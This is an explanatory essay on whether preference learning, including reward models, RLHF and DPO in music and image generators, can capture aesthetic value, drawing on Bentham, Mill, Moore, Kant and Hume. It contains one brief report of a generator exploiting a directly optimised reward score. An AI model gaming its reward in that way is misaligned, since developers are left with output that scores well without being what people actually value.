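# Can preference learning represent aesthetic pleasure and other non-utilitarian values?

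## How a machine learns from human preferences

Preference learning means fitting a model to people's choices or rankings so that it predicts which option they would prefer. Developers of systems that generate text, images and music use it to bring the output closer to what people like. In a typical case, a user asks a music generator for upbeat workout music, listens to the two songs it produces and picks one. The developer stores her request, both recordings and her choice. A person whose choices or ratings serve as training data in this way is called an annotator.

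One choice carries very little information, but a few hundred thousand can change what a generator produces. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, showed this for music using MusicLM, a model that turns a written description into audio. MusicLM had learned from recordings to continue a piece of audio in a likely way, which is not necessarily a good way. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) argues that such training captures surface patterns but misses what listeners find beautiful or moving. Developers use comparisons to try to teach models what this training misses.

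### Collecting comparisons

Cideron and colleagues put MusicLM on a public website. For each prompt, users received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them. The team gave no instructions about what to listen for because it wanted to capture users' overall taste rather than their judgments of particular attributes. After discarding choices by users who had not played both clips, the team had 300,000 pairs.

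Other developers collect fewer judgements, but from experts. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, had music experts rank four versions of each requested song and kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked versions, which left about 2,000 pairs. By contrast, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model of visual taste trained on around 5 million votes from a public leaderboard, covering images by more than 100 generators.

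People can be asked to compare pairs instead of giving marks out of ten, and this is sometimes easier for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found this in some domains when people judged short clips. It applied an early version of the whole procedure to video games and simulated robots. The developers of the image generator ERNIE-Image chose pairs because they yield more stable and reproducible labels, according to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026). They also screened annotators with an aesthetic test, and found that when several people judged the same pool of images in one tournament, their implicit standards interfered with one another.

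Models can also learn from ratings instead of pairs. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares training on pairs with training on five-point ratings, and the ratings led to images with better visual quality and fewer artefacts. Annotators rated qualities such as clarity, lighting and structural correctness, so the result probably applies more to craftsmanship than to taste.

### From choices to scores

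The next step is to fit a reward model, a trained model that gives an output a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it. In *MusicRL* the reward model takes in the written prompt and the audio, and puts out a single number. Annotators never supplied such numbers, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

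$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $A \succ B$ means that the annotator prefers A. If the first song scores 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model predicts that listeners will choose the first song about 69% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

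Fitting runs the same formula in the other direction. The choices are known and the scores are not, and training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all recorded pairs. If the annotator picks the first song, the pair contributes $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If she picks the second, it contributes 1.17. A choice of the first song pushes the two scores a little further apart, while a choice of the second pulls them together rather harder, and the pushes balance when the predicted rate equals the observed one. Because the reward model computes its scores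 from the audio, it can also score songs that nobody has compared.

Cideron and colleagues fitted their reward model to 285,000 pairs and tested it on the other 15,000. It gave the higher score to the clip the user had chosen in 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Members of the team listened to 156 of the pairs and did no better, also agreeing with the users 60% of the time. When people compare summaries of text, they agree with one another 73 to 77% of the time. The team took the lower agreement on music as a sign of how subjective musical preference is. That seems fair, although with only 156 pairs the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

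### What the scores leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Songs scored 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69% as songs scored 1.2 and 0.4, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores does not change any predicted choice. If annotators only compare songs made for the same prompt, their choices therefore do not determine whether a fine lullaby scores above a mediocre techno track.

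The scores also have no natural zero. A listener may love both songs or find both unbearable, and the gap between their scores will be the same if she picks the first equally often in each case. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025), a public site for comparing music generators, lets listeners answer that both songs are bad, but the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent that answer. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which they counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them. They left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

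A large gap means that people reliably choose the same way, not necessarily that their preference is strong. The gap will be wide if nearly every listener finds the first song very slightly better. It will be zero if half of them love the first and dislike the second, while the other half feel the reverse.

The model treats the remaining variation as noise, meaning random error rather than information about what people value. In the example, 31 of 100 listeners choose the second song. Some may have been distracted, some may have wavered, and some may have a settled liking for that kind of music, but the fitted score is the same whatever the mixture. The formula also links the predictions for different pairs of songs. If listeners prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, the two score gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6, so the model must predict that they prefer A to C 83% of the time.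 If they actually split evenly between A and C, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and the model treats the differences between its predictions and the observed rates as noise.

Christiano and colleagues added another allowance for error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however far apart the options are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call models of this family "noisily rational". These models assume that a person has a utility function, which represents a preference ordering by assigning numbers to options, and that she departs from it only at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from it in systematic ways.

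### From scores to a new generator

Once the reward model exists, training can go on without anyone listening. The generator produces songs for a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring songs become more probable. The name for the whole sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective is

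$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the generator as it was at the start. The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for outputs resembling those it was trained on, and an unrestrained generator may collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

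The procedure worked for music. Cideron and colleagues generated clips for 101 prompts and had three raters judge each comparison. All the raters had more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles. Excluding ties, they favoured the version trained on user choices over the original MusicLM 74% of the time. The team lists as a limitation that the raters were not the users whose choices had trained the model.

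Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model can be dispensed with, and their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has become a common alternative. The RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best generator takes the original probability of each output and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this says that an output's score equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, that term cancels, and one can write the loss directly in terms of the generator:

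$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training then raises the probability of the chosen song relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the generator has the order most wrong. The generator acts as its own reward model, and the method makes the same assumption about human choice as above, including that choices are noisy.

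Feng and colleagues applied DPO directly to their 2,000 expert pairs. Some developers combine DPO with reward models. In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Bradley-Terry loss to fit separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and agreement with the prompt. They ran DPO first, for the overall structure of a song, and then a method that optimises the reward scores directly. They found the second method better for fine detail but easier for the generator to exploit.

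### Three things "represent" can mean

The claim that a system trained like this represents what the annotators value can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Researchers can test how well a model predicts people's judgements by hiding some of their choices from it and counting how many it predicts correctly. The *MusicRL* reward model predicted 60% correctly.

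Playing people the results tests whether a system produces work they value, and the figure for *MusicRL* was 74%. A weak predictor could yield this clear improvement because the reward model only had to point in a roughly useful direction, and training then moved the generator a long way in it. A reward model may also predict choices between existing songs well but be a bad guide to the unfamiliar ones that a generator produces when it is trained to maximize its score.

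A model may instead encode why people value something, but nothing in the pipeline requires this, and the reasons are hard to recover afterwards. Cideron and colleagues tried to recover them for users' choices between music clips. Hiding the prompt from the reward model hardly changed its accuracy. Always picking the clip that an automatic measure judged closer to the prompt matched users' choices only 51.6% of the time, and always picking the one with the better estimated sound quality matched them 53.3% of the time. Cutting the audio to between three and five seconds lowered the reward model's accuracy to 56%, so part of what mattered to listeners took longer than that to emerge. The team calls the unexplained part musicality, but the name doesn't explain why listeners preferred one clip to another.

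Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the gap between recorded choices and the reasons behind them is one of principle, because people construct preferences out of reasons and values and apply evaluative concepts when they choose. A listener may reject a song as sentimental, a word that both describes and judges it, but the record shows only the rejection. Some developers do collect reasons. Kim and colleagues invite listeners to explain their votes in writing, hoping to learn more than the votes alone can show. *RationalRewards* (2026) presents a reward model for images that writes rationales along with its judgements, and reports that it beats the openly available models that give only a score. However, success was measured by accuracy on pairwise comparisons, and a rationale that improves prediction need not be the annotator's actual reason.

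### The question

Can records of which output a person preferred, and the scores fitted to them, capture what people value in art, music and emotional experience? Many philosophers hold that this value is neither usefulness nor a quantity of welfare. If they are right, a single number per song may be the wrong kind of measure. The question matters in practice because developers already use such records to train generators. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that training music generators on preferences after their main training has become increasingly common. Image generators learn from millions of votes, and storytelling was among the early uses of the method on language models. In all of these, the score determines what the generator learns to produce more of, and training does not protect qualities the score misses, except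 through a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

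## Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" has three meanings, and doubts about giving each song a single number often start from that word. Decision theorists call such a number a utility, and many philosophers deny that beauty is utility. These two claims imply that the number cannot capture beauty only if "utility" has the same meaning in both.

In ordinary speech, utility is usefulness for some other purpose. A song has it if it helps a runner keep pace or helps sell a car. In utilitarian moral philosophy, utility is welfare, which the classical utilitarians understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. In decision theory, a utility function represents the ordering of a person's preferences. It gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it, whatever her reasons.

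Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" for both usefulness and welfare. In *Happiness Is the Greatest Good*, he defines it as an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and adds that these all come to the same thing. But in *The Rationale of Reward*, he divides the arts and sciences into those of "amusement and curiosity" and those of "utility, immediate and remote". A tune that merely amuses people has utility under his definition but not under this division.

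### Denying that beauty is utility

If utility means usefulness, the claim that aesthetic value does not reduce to utility means that a thing's beauty is not the same as its usefulness. Few people would dispute this. A hymn may draw people to church, for example, but that is not what makes it beautiful.

The claim about usefulness does not settle the one about welfare, because utilitarians also think that some things are worth having for their own sake. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, explains that for utilitarians, sweets have intrinsic value because they are pleasant in themselves, while penicillin is valuable for its consequences. A song could have intrinsic value in the same way as sweets. Anyone who denies that beauty is welfare has to hold that a song's beauty is something other than the pleasure or well-being people get from it, and philosophers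 of art disagree about that.

Even a utilitarian can accept part of this denial. In his introduction to *Bentham and the Arts* (Julius, Quinn and Schofield, 2020), Philip Schofield recounts that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill held that one can view any action morally (as right or wrong), aesthetically (for its beauty) or sympathetically (for whether it is lovable). Mill thought Bentham's mistake was to treat the moral view as the only one.

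If a utility function only represents an ordering, the claim becomes the mathematical one that no assignment of numbers reproduces a person's aesthetic preferences. This is false for a large class of preferences.

### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose a curator ranks a finite set $X$ of paintings. Write $x \succsim y$ if she holds $x$ to be at least as good as $y$. Her ranking is complete if, for any two paintings, $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$ (both, if she finds them equally good). It is transitive if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$ always imply $x \succsim z$. Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function, and counting is enough to construct one:

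$$u(x) = \text{the number of paintings } z \text{ in } X \text{ with } x \succsim z$$

If $x \succsim y$, then by transitivity $x$ is at least as good as everything that $y$ is at least as good as, so its count is no lower. If she strictly prefers $y$ to $x$, the count for $y$ includes everything in the count for $x$, plus $y$ itself, so it is higher. The numbers therefore reproduce the ranking. Conversely, any ranking that numbers reproduce must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

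With five paintings and no ties, the best gets 5 and the worst gets 1. The proof does not depend on why the curator ranks them as she does. She may care only about how well each composition holds together, dislike looking at the winner, and doubt that any of the five has ever benefited anyone. A dealer who ranked the same paintings by resale price might arrive at the same order, and then the same function would represent him too, because it records the order but not the reasons for it. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers also mean nothing, since 1000, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent the same order.

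If the set of options is infinite but can be listed one after another, completeness and transitivity still suffice. We can give the $n$th option on the list a weight of $1/2^n$ and add up weights instead of counting options. If there are too many options to list, there must also be a listable subset $Z$ such that, whenever the person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, some $z$ in $Z$ satisfies $x \succsim z \succsim y$. When the options are points in ordinary space, it is enough for preferences to also be continuous, meaning that a strict preference survives any sufficiently small change in the options.

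Someone who ranks paintings by beauty and uses size only to break ties violates this condition if beauty and size both vary continuously. At each level of beauty, a larger painting must score higher than a smaller one, so there is an interval between their scores. Intervals for different levels cannot overlap, and each contains a fraction. But there are more levels of beauty than fractions, so no such scores exist. This problem hardly matters for generated music, because a 20-second recording in a given digital format is one of a finite number of possible files, and the counting construction covers them all.

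For the differences between utilities to be meaningful, preferences must include more than a ranking of outcomes. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite among the foundations of the preference-based approach to AI, people also rank lotteries. These rankings must be complete and transitive, and must meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A to B after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Her utilities are then fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, and she ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

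For example, a concertgoer prefers the opera to a string quartet and the quartet to a brass band. She is indifferent between the quartet and a gamble with a 70% chance of the opera and a 30% chance of the band. If the opera has utility 1 and the band 0, the quartet has utility 0.7. This "cardinal" utility still need not measure pleasure, because the quartet would have a higher utility for a friend who enjoys each concert exactly as much as she does but dislikes gambling.

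The scores in a reward model come from the Bradley-Terry model, not from either construction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general model, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility multiplied by a parameter for how consistently the person chooses. Bradley-Terry is a special case of this model, so each score is a utility multiplied by that parameter. A gap of 0.8 between two scores could therefore come from a consistent listener with a small difference in utility or an erratic one with a large difference.

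RLHF nevertheless averages these scores as though they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. A generator is in effect a lottery over songs, and training raises its expected score. Suppose one generator always produces songs that score 1, while another produces songs that score 3 and −1.2 equally often, for an average of 0.9. Ignoring the penalty for departing from the original model, RLHF favours the first. A listener might prefer the second if she would sit through a bad song for the chance of a superb one, but this preference can't be inferred from her comparisons between finished songs.

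### An argument that changes its subject

The argument from the word "utility" runs as follows:

1. Aesthetic value is not utility.
2. Reward models represent utility.
3. Therefore, reward models cannot represent aesthetic value.

If utility means usefulness, the first premise is true but the second is false. The visitors who compared MusicLM's clips could award a trophy for any reason, and the formula for fitting scores to their choices contains no term for usefulness. If utility means welfare, the first premise is a serious position, but the second is still false. Nobody measured the visitors' pleasure. They may often have chosen the clip that pleased them more, but one could fit the same kind of model to the choices of a critic who ignores her own enjoyment.

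If "utility" means a numerical representation of an ordering, the second premise is roughly true, allowing for chance in people's choices. But the first premise then means that aesthetic preferences can't be represented numerically, and the counting construction shows that this is false for anyone whose ranking is complete and transitive. So both premises can be true only if "utility" means something different in each.

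It has another gap. One thing can represent another without being identical to it, as the height of a column of mercury represents temperature. Even if scores measured pleasure, and beauty were not pleasure, the scores could still track beauty as long as pleasure and beauty rose and fell together. They would fail when a shallow song pleased people more than a fine one, and only evidence about songs and listeners can show how often that happens.

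Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of the worry in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values and 87% use utility maximisation. They argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to, among other things, monism, the view that a single value such as happiness explains the value of everything else.

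That does not follow from the mathematics. A juror who weighs a film's photography against its acting and its honesty, and arrives at a complete and transitive ranking, has a utility function even though she cares about several things. Smart and colleagues' annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation but only 54% of the time on whether it was monist or pluralist. Monism may just have been harder to spot, but we would also expect this difference if using utility maximisation did not commit a paper to either view. Smart and colleagues are more convincing when they complain that most of the papers never define the values they claim to serve, since nobody can tell from a score for each film what the juror was weighing.

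### Push-pin, poetry and the competent judge

Whether beauty is a kind of pleasure still matters, because annotators presumably often choose what pleases them. If Bentham was right, choosing this way is close to what they ought to do.

In his best-known remark on the subject, Bentham wrote that, if we set prejudice aside, a simple game like push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry, and worth more if it gives more pleasure. He added that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few relish music and poetry. In *Enlightenment unrefined*, Quinn shows how this fits with Bentham's account of taste as a disposition to derive pleasure from an object. In Bentham's view, a critic who condemns other people's pleasures as bad taste has no standard other than pleasure to appeal to.

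A public vote on songs does not measure what Bentham cared about, although it resembles a Benthamite measure in giving critics no special weight. Suppose 60 people get one unit more pleasure from push-pin than from poetry, and 40 people get five units more from poetry. Poetry wins by 200 units to 60, but push-pin wins the vote. A vote also misses later effects, which a listener choosing between two short clips cannot report. Vergara stresses that, for a utilitarian, the value of a pleasure includes what it leads to as well as how pleasant it is at the time. Bentham believed that music had good effects of this kind. According to Julius and colleagues, he thought that it kept people out of mischief and that its sounds resembled those of social feelings such as condolence and shared joy.

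Mill wanted to say that poetry was better as a pleasure, and his test for this looks rather like preference learning with selected annotators. In *Utilitarianism*, he holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any sense of moral obligation to do so. If they disagree, the majority decides. He saw no other way to settle such questions, even the question of which of two pains is more acute.

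Mill's conditions are demanding, though. *MusicRL* excluded choices by users who had not played both clips, which met only the easiest condition. Mill's judges must also be able to enjoy both pleasures, and he calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that soon dies without nourishment. He also says that people often give in to a nearer pleasure that they know to be the lesser one. By his standard, a log of website clicks would be poor evidence unless somebody could distinguish considered preferences from choices that reflect weakness or lost capacity.

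G. E. Moore objected that Mill had abandoned the view that pleasure is the only good, because if the quality of a pleasure counts as well as its amount, then something besides pleasure is good as an end. Vergara replies that "quality" here just means the properties of a pleasure other than its quantity, just as a gallon of wine differs in quality from a gallon of water without necessarily being better. Moore's objection still has some force, since Mill calls the preferred pleasure superior in quality. But the dispute is over what the judges' ranking measures, and their utility function would be the same either way.

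One claim of Mill's does seem to threaten a single scale. He says that competent judges would not give up a higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower one that their nature is capable of. Even this is easy to represent if the higher pleasure comes in whole units. Let $h$ be the number of poems a person reads and $p \geq 0$ the amount of push-pin she plays, and set

$$u(h, p) = h + \frac{p}{1 + p}$$

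More push-pin is always better, but no amount of it makes up for losing a poem, since the fraction never reaches 1. The difficulty returns only if the amount of poetry also varies continuously, because she is then like the person who ranks paintings by beauty and breaks ties by size.

### A beautiful world that nobody sees

Bentham and Mill both tie the value of art to somebody's experience of it. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that beautiful things are worth producing only as possible objects of contemplation. In response, Moore questioned this link between value and experience.

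Moore answers by imagining two worlds in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). One contains mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in the most exquisite proportions. The other is a heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks the beautiful world's existence would still be better, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we had nothing better to pursue. If he is right, its beauty has value apart from anyone's experience. He accepts that this value is modest, and says that in any actual choice some effect on conscious beings should always come before mere beauty.

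In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick gives two reasons for the opposite view. First, he thinks that on calm reflection, things like beauty and knowledge seem important only because they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. Second, he argues that common-sense praise of beauty is roughly proportional to the pleasure it produces, though he concedes that this cannot be conclusive because some cultivated people judge otherwise.

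The second ground is weak for another reason. If beauty were valuable in itself and people also enjoyed perceiving it, praise and pleasure would still rise together. But Moore's case has a weakness too. Anyone who compares his worlds has to picture them, and the pleasure of picturing the beautiful one may influence the verdict.

Preference data could not settle this disagreement. In the usual data, people hear or see both options before they choose, so every beautiful thing comes with an experience of it. A model on which people value the beauty of the song and a model on which they value the experience of hearing it can therefore predict exactly the same choices. The form of a reward model could not settle the disagreement either. A music reward model computes its score from the prompt and the audio, so a song gets the same score whether a million people hear it or the developer deletes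 it unheard. This may resemble Moore's position, but only because the number of listeners is not an input.

One could instead describe Moore's two worlds to annotators and ask which should exist. If they all chose the beautiful one, a utility function could represent this by assigning 1 to the beautiful world and 0 to the ugly one, so utility in the ordering sense can cover things that nobody experiences. But the result would show only that people have this preference, and Sidgwick had an explanation for such preferences. He thought that people are happier if they pursue beauty, truth and freedom for their own sakes, without constantly thinking of happiness. People with that habit might well prefer the beautiful world even if unseen beauty were worth nothing.

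### Objections that remain

Preference learning may still not work for art even after the word "utility" is clarified. If the value of a song lies in the experience of hearing it, a choice is only indirect evidence of that value. A listener may pick the song she wants others to see her enjoying, or fail to predict which song will move her on the tenth hearing. Sidgwick defined pleasure broadly, as any kind of consciousness that is desirable. A lament that leaves someone in tears can therefore count as pleasure if she wants the experience, but a record of her choice does not show whether she had that experience.

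The theorem also assumes a complete ranking, and people may not have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this one of their main criticisms of reward and utility functions as models of human preference. A person may refuse to rank a novel against a cathedral without thinking them equally good, but a reward model that scores both will rank them anyway. Sidgwick raised a related problem when he asked people who saw beauty, truth and happiness as separate ends what common standard they would use to compare them. He had found no answer that he thought deserved serious consideration, and took this as a reason to make happiness the only end. Someone who doesn't insist on a common standard could instead conclude that these ends don't have one.

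Finally, the theorem applies to one person's ranking, but developers usually pool many people's choices. Suppose one listener ranks three songs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and transitive, so each listener has a utility function. But two of the three listeners prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no scores can reproduce these majorities. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal for all three songs, although no listener thinks any two are equally good.

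## What makes something aesthetically valuable

A utility function can represent a ranking of novels by beauty as easily as a ranking by enjoyment. Which ranking a developer gets depends on the standard annotators used when they chose. Whether it captures aesthetic value, the value of a thing as an object of appreciation, depends on what makes something aesthetically valuable. Philosophers give competing accounts of this, and developers would need different data depending on which account they accept.

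### Liking a work and judging it good

A reader can enjoy every chapter of *The Da Vinci Code* and still think it a poor novel. She can also consider *Middlemarch* a great novel without enjoying it. These views are consistent because "I like it" describes her own response, while "it is good" is a claim about the book that another reader could dispute.

Researchers can ask people which of two works they like more or which is better. A reader comparing a thriller with *Middlemarch* will probably name the thriller if asked which she prefers, and *Middlemarch* if asked which is the better novel. Many prompts don't specify which judgment is wanted, including the one on MusicLM's public website. Most visitors there probably chose the clip they liked more, since they had requested the music themselves and nobody asked them to defend their choice. The experts who ranked songs for Feng and colleagues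 may have come closer to judging quality. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions about the same pairs.

Without that check, one score can mix answers about which book annotators like more with answers about which book is better. Suppose 80% of annotators like the thriller more, but only 30% think it is the better book. If half of them answer each question, the thriller wins 55% of the comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry scores. The lead would be the same if every annotator reported which book they liked more and 55% chose the thriller.

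### Kant: a pleasure that others ought to share

Kant argued in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that people who call something beautiful base the judgement on their own pleasure, but still demand that others agree and think that anyone who disagrees lacks taste. He contrasts the beautiful with the agreeable, which is whatever pleases the senses. Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable to him, but Kant thinks it would be laughable to defend a poem as "beautiful for me".

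The pleasures also differ, because enjoying the wine makes a person want more of it, while pleasure in beauty is disinterested. It does not depend on wanting the object or caring whether it exists. A man looking at a palace may complain that the rich wasted people's labour on it, or say that on a desert island he would not bother to wish for one. Kant grants all this but replies that the question was only whether the sight of the palace pleases him.

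Kant derives the demand for agreement from this disinterest:

1. A person who finds the palace beautiful takes a pleasure in it that does not rest on any desire of hers.
2. She therefore cannot trace the pleasure to anything private to herself.
3. So she must suppose that it comes from something she shares with everyone.
4. She may therefore expect everyone else to feel it.

The argument moves too quickly from ruling out desires to ruling out everything private. A quirk of hearing or upbringing could make a melody pleasing to one person without giving her any stake in it. Kant tries to close this gap by tracing the pleasure to a free play between imagination and understanding, two powers that everyone needs in order to know anything. This makes the demand that others agree more plausible, but it also makes it hard to see why everything we can recognise isn't beautiful. Kant also concedes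 that people often misapply the word "beautiful".

On this account, many of the choices in a preference dataset are the wrong kind of evidence about beauty. The user who wanted workout music had a use for it, and Kant remarks that we can tell which people have taste in food only once they have eaten enough. The data would have to come from people with nothing at stake, who also said whether they merely enjoyed a song or thought that everyone should. Even then, agreement would not prove that a song is beautiful. Kant says that if a man gets no pleasure from a poem, a hundred people praising it may make him doubt his taste but cannot establish that the poem is beautiful. A judge should compare her response with the judgements others could make rather than the ones they have made, and a dataset can contain only the latter.

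Kant observes that we say a host has taste if he knows how to please all his guests, but that the host's rules are only general ones, drawn from experience of what people tend to enjoy. A reward model fitted to pooled choices acquires similar knowledge, which by Kant's standard is knowledge of the agreeable, however accurate it becomes.

### Hume: the verdict of good judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume gives more authority to people's actual judgements, though not to everyone's. He starts from a conflict within common sense. People say there is no disputing about taste, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so cannot be mistaken. Yet they find it absurd to call John Ogilby, a minor poet, Milton's equal. Hume compares calling them equals to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

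Hume argues that certain qualities naturally please human beings, but few people are in a fit state to respond to them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls the ability to notice such small ingredients delicacy. A true judge also has good sense, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

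Defining good works as those that good judges like looks circular if we recognise good judges by their liking for good works. Hume answers that whether somebody has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, however hard it is to settle. This answer is convincing for delicacy, which a developer could test by putting one instrument slightly out of tune in one of two copies of a recording and seeing which annotators notice. Prejudice is harder to test for, because critics who share one will not see it in each other. Hume may have had such a prejudice himself. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan as the equal of Joseph Addison, but many later critics have ranked Bunyan higher.

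A dataset built on Hume's principles would have few annotators, chosen by a demanding test. The developers of ERNIE-Image took a step in this direction by giving their annotators an aesthetic test. The judges would also need calm, attention and more than one encounter with each work. Hume thinks that a first reading is too hurried to show how the parts relate, and that some florid beauties please at first but soon lose their appeal. Such beauties have an advantage when annotators hear a 20-second clip only once. Ideally the records would cover centuries, since Hume takes the lasting admiration for Homer, from Athens to Paris and London, as better evidence than any single critic's response.

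*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that *Of the Standard of Taste* contains a second standard, the general rules of art. Hume regards these rules as observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, and says we learn them from cases where a quality appears alone and in a high degree. Comparisons between two versions of a song that differ in only one respect would supply this sort of evidence, but ordinary pairs differ in dozens of ways.

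Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges. If six of ten true judges prefer one poem to another, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.4 higher, although the judges have not reached a joint verdict. Hume expects some splits like this. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume calls such preferences innocent and says no standard can decide between them. But he also thinks a critic is wrong to approve only of the style that suits him. A true judge's favourites are therefore a poor guide to her verdicts, and anyone building a dataset would have to ask judges for both.

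### Hedonism: the pleasure of a proper encounter

Aesthetic hedonism is the view that an object's aesthetic value consists in the value of the experience, usually pleasure, that it gives people who appreciate it properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009, revised 2026) treats this as the prevailing view, although James Shelley, who wrote the entry, is one of the view's leading critics.

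Hedonists think aesthetic value is a value because beautiful things give pleasure, which everyone has reason to seek. As van der Berg explains in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, this does not settle what makes the value aesthetic, but it suggests looking for a distinctive kind of experience. Many philosophers have answered that the pleasure must come from what we perceive with the senses, such as colour and sound. That suits painting and music, but it leaves out the beauty of a novel's plot. Frank Sibley's broader answer is that we perceive the aesthetic quality itself. A reader can feel a novel's power even if she cannot see or hear what gives it that power. On either view, a dataset would have to separate a listener's pleasure in a song from her pleasure in the holiday it reminds her of.

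The phrase "when properly appreciated" goes back to Monroe Beardsley. He first held that an object's aesthetic value lies in its capacity to give aesthetic gratification. He then saw that this made it impossible to overrate an object, since nobody can get more gratification from it than it has the capacity to give. So he added that the experience of the object must be correct and complete. A correct experience can require knowing facts that are not visible in the work. Kendall Walton imagined a society that makes "guernicas", reliefs which all share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but bulge out from the wall in different ways. People used to guernicas would find the flat original cold or bland, although it is violent and dynamic when seen as a painting. Annotators would therefore need to know what kind of work they were judging.

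Beardsley's qualification can also reverse a ranking. Suppose nine of ten listeners get 2 units of pleasure from a difficult string quartet, and the tenth, who can follow it, gets 9. All ten get 5 units from a pop song. The pop song wins nine votes to one, a lead of 2.2 in the scores, and gives more pleasure on average, 5 units to 2.7. But if only the tenth listener has experienced the quartet correctly and completely, the quartet is better. Testing this would require a measure of each listener's pleasure and evidence of how well she had understood the work.

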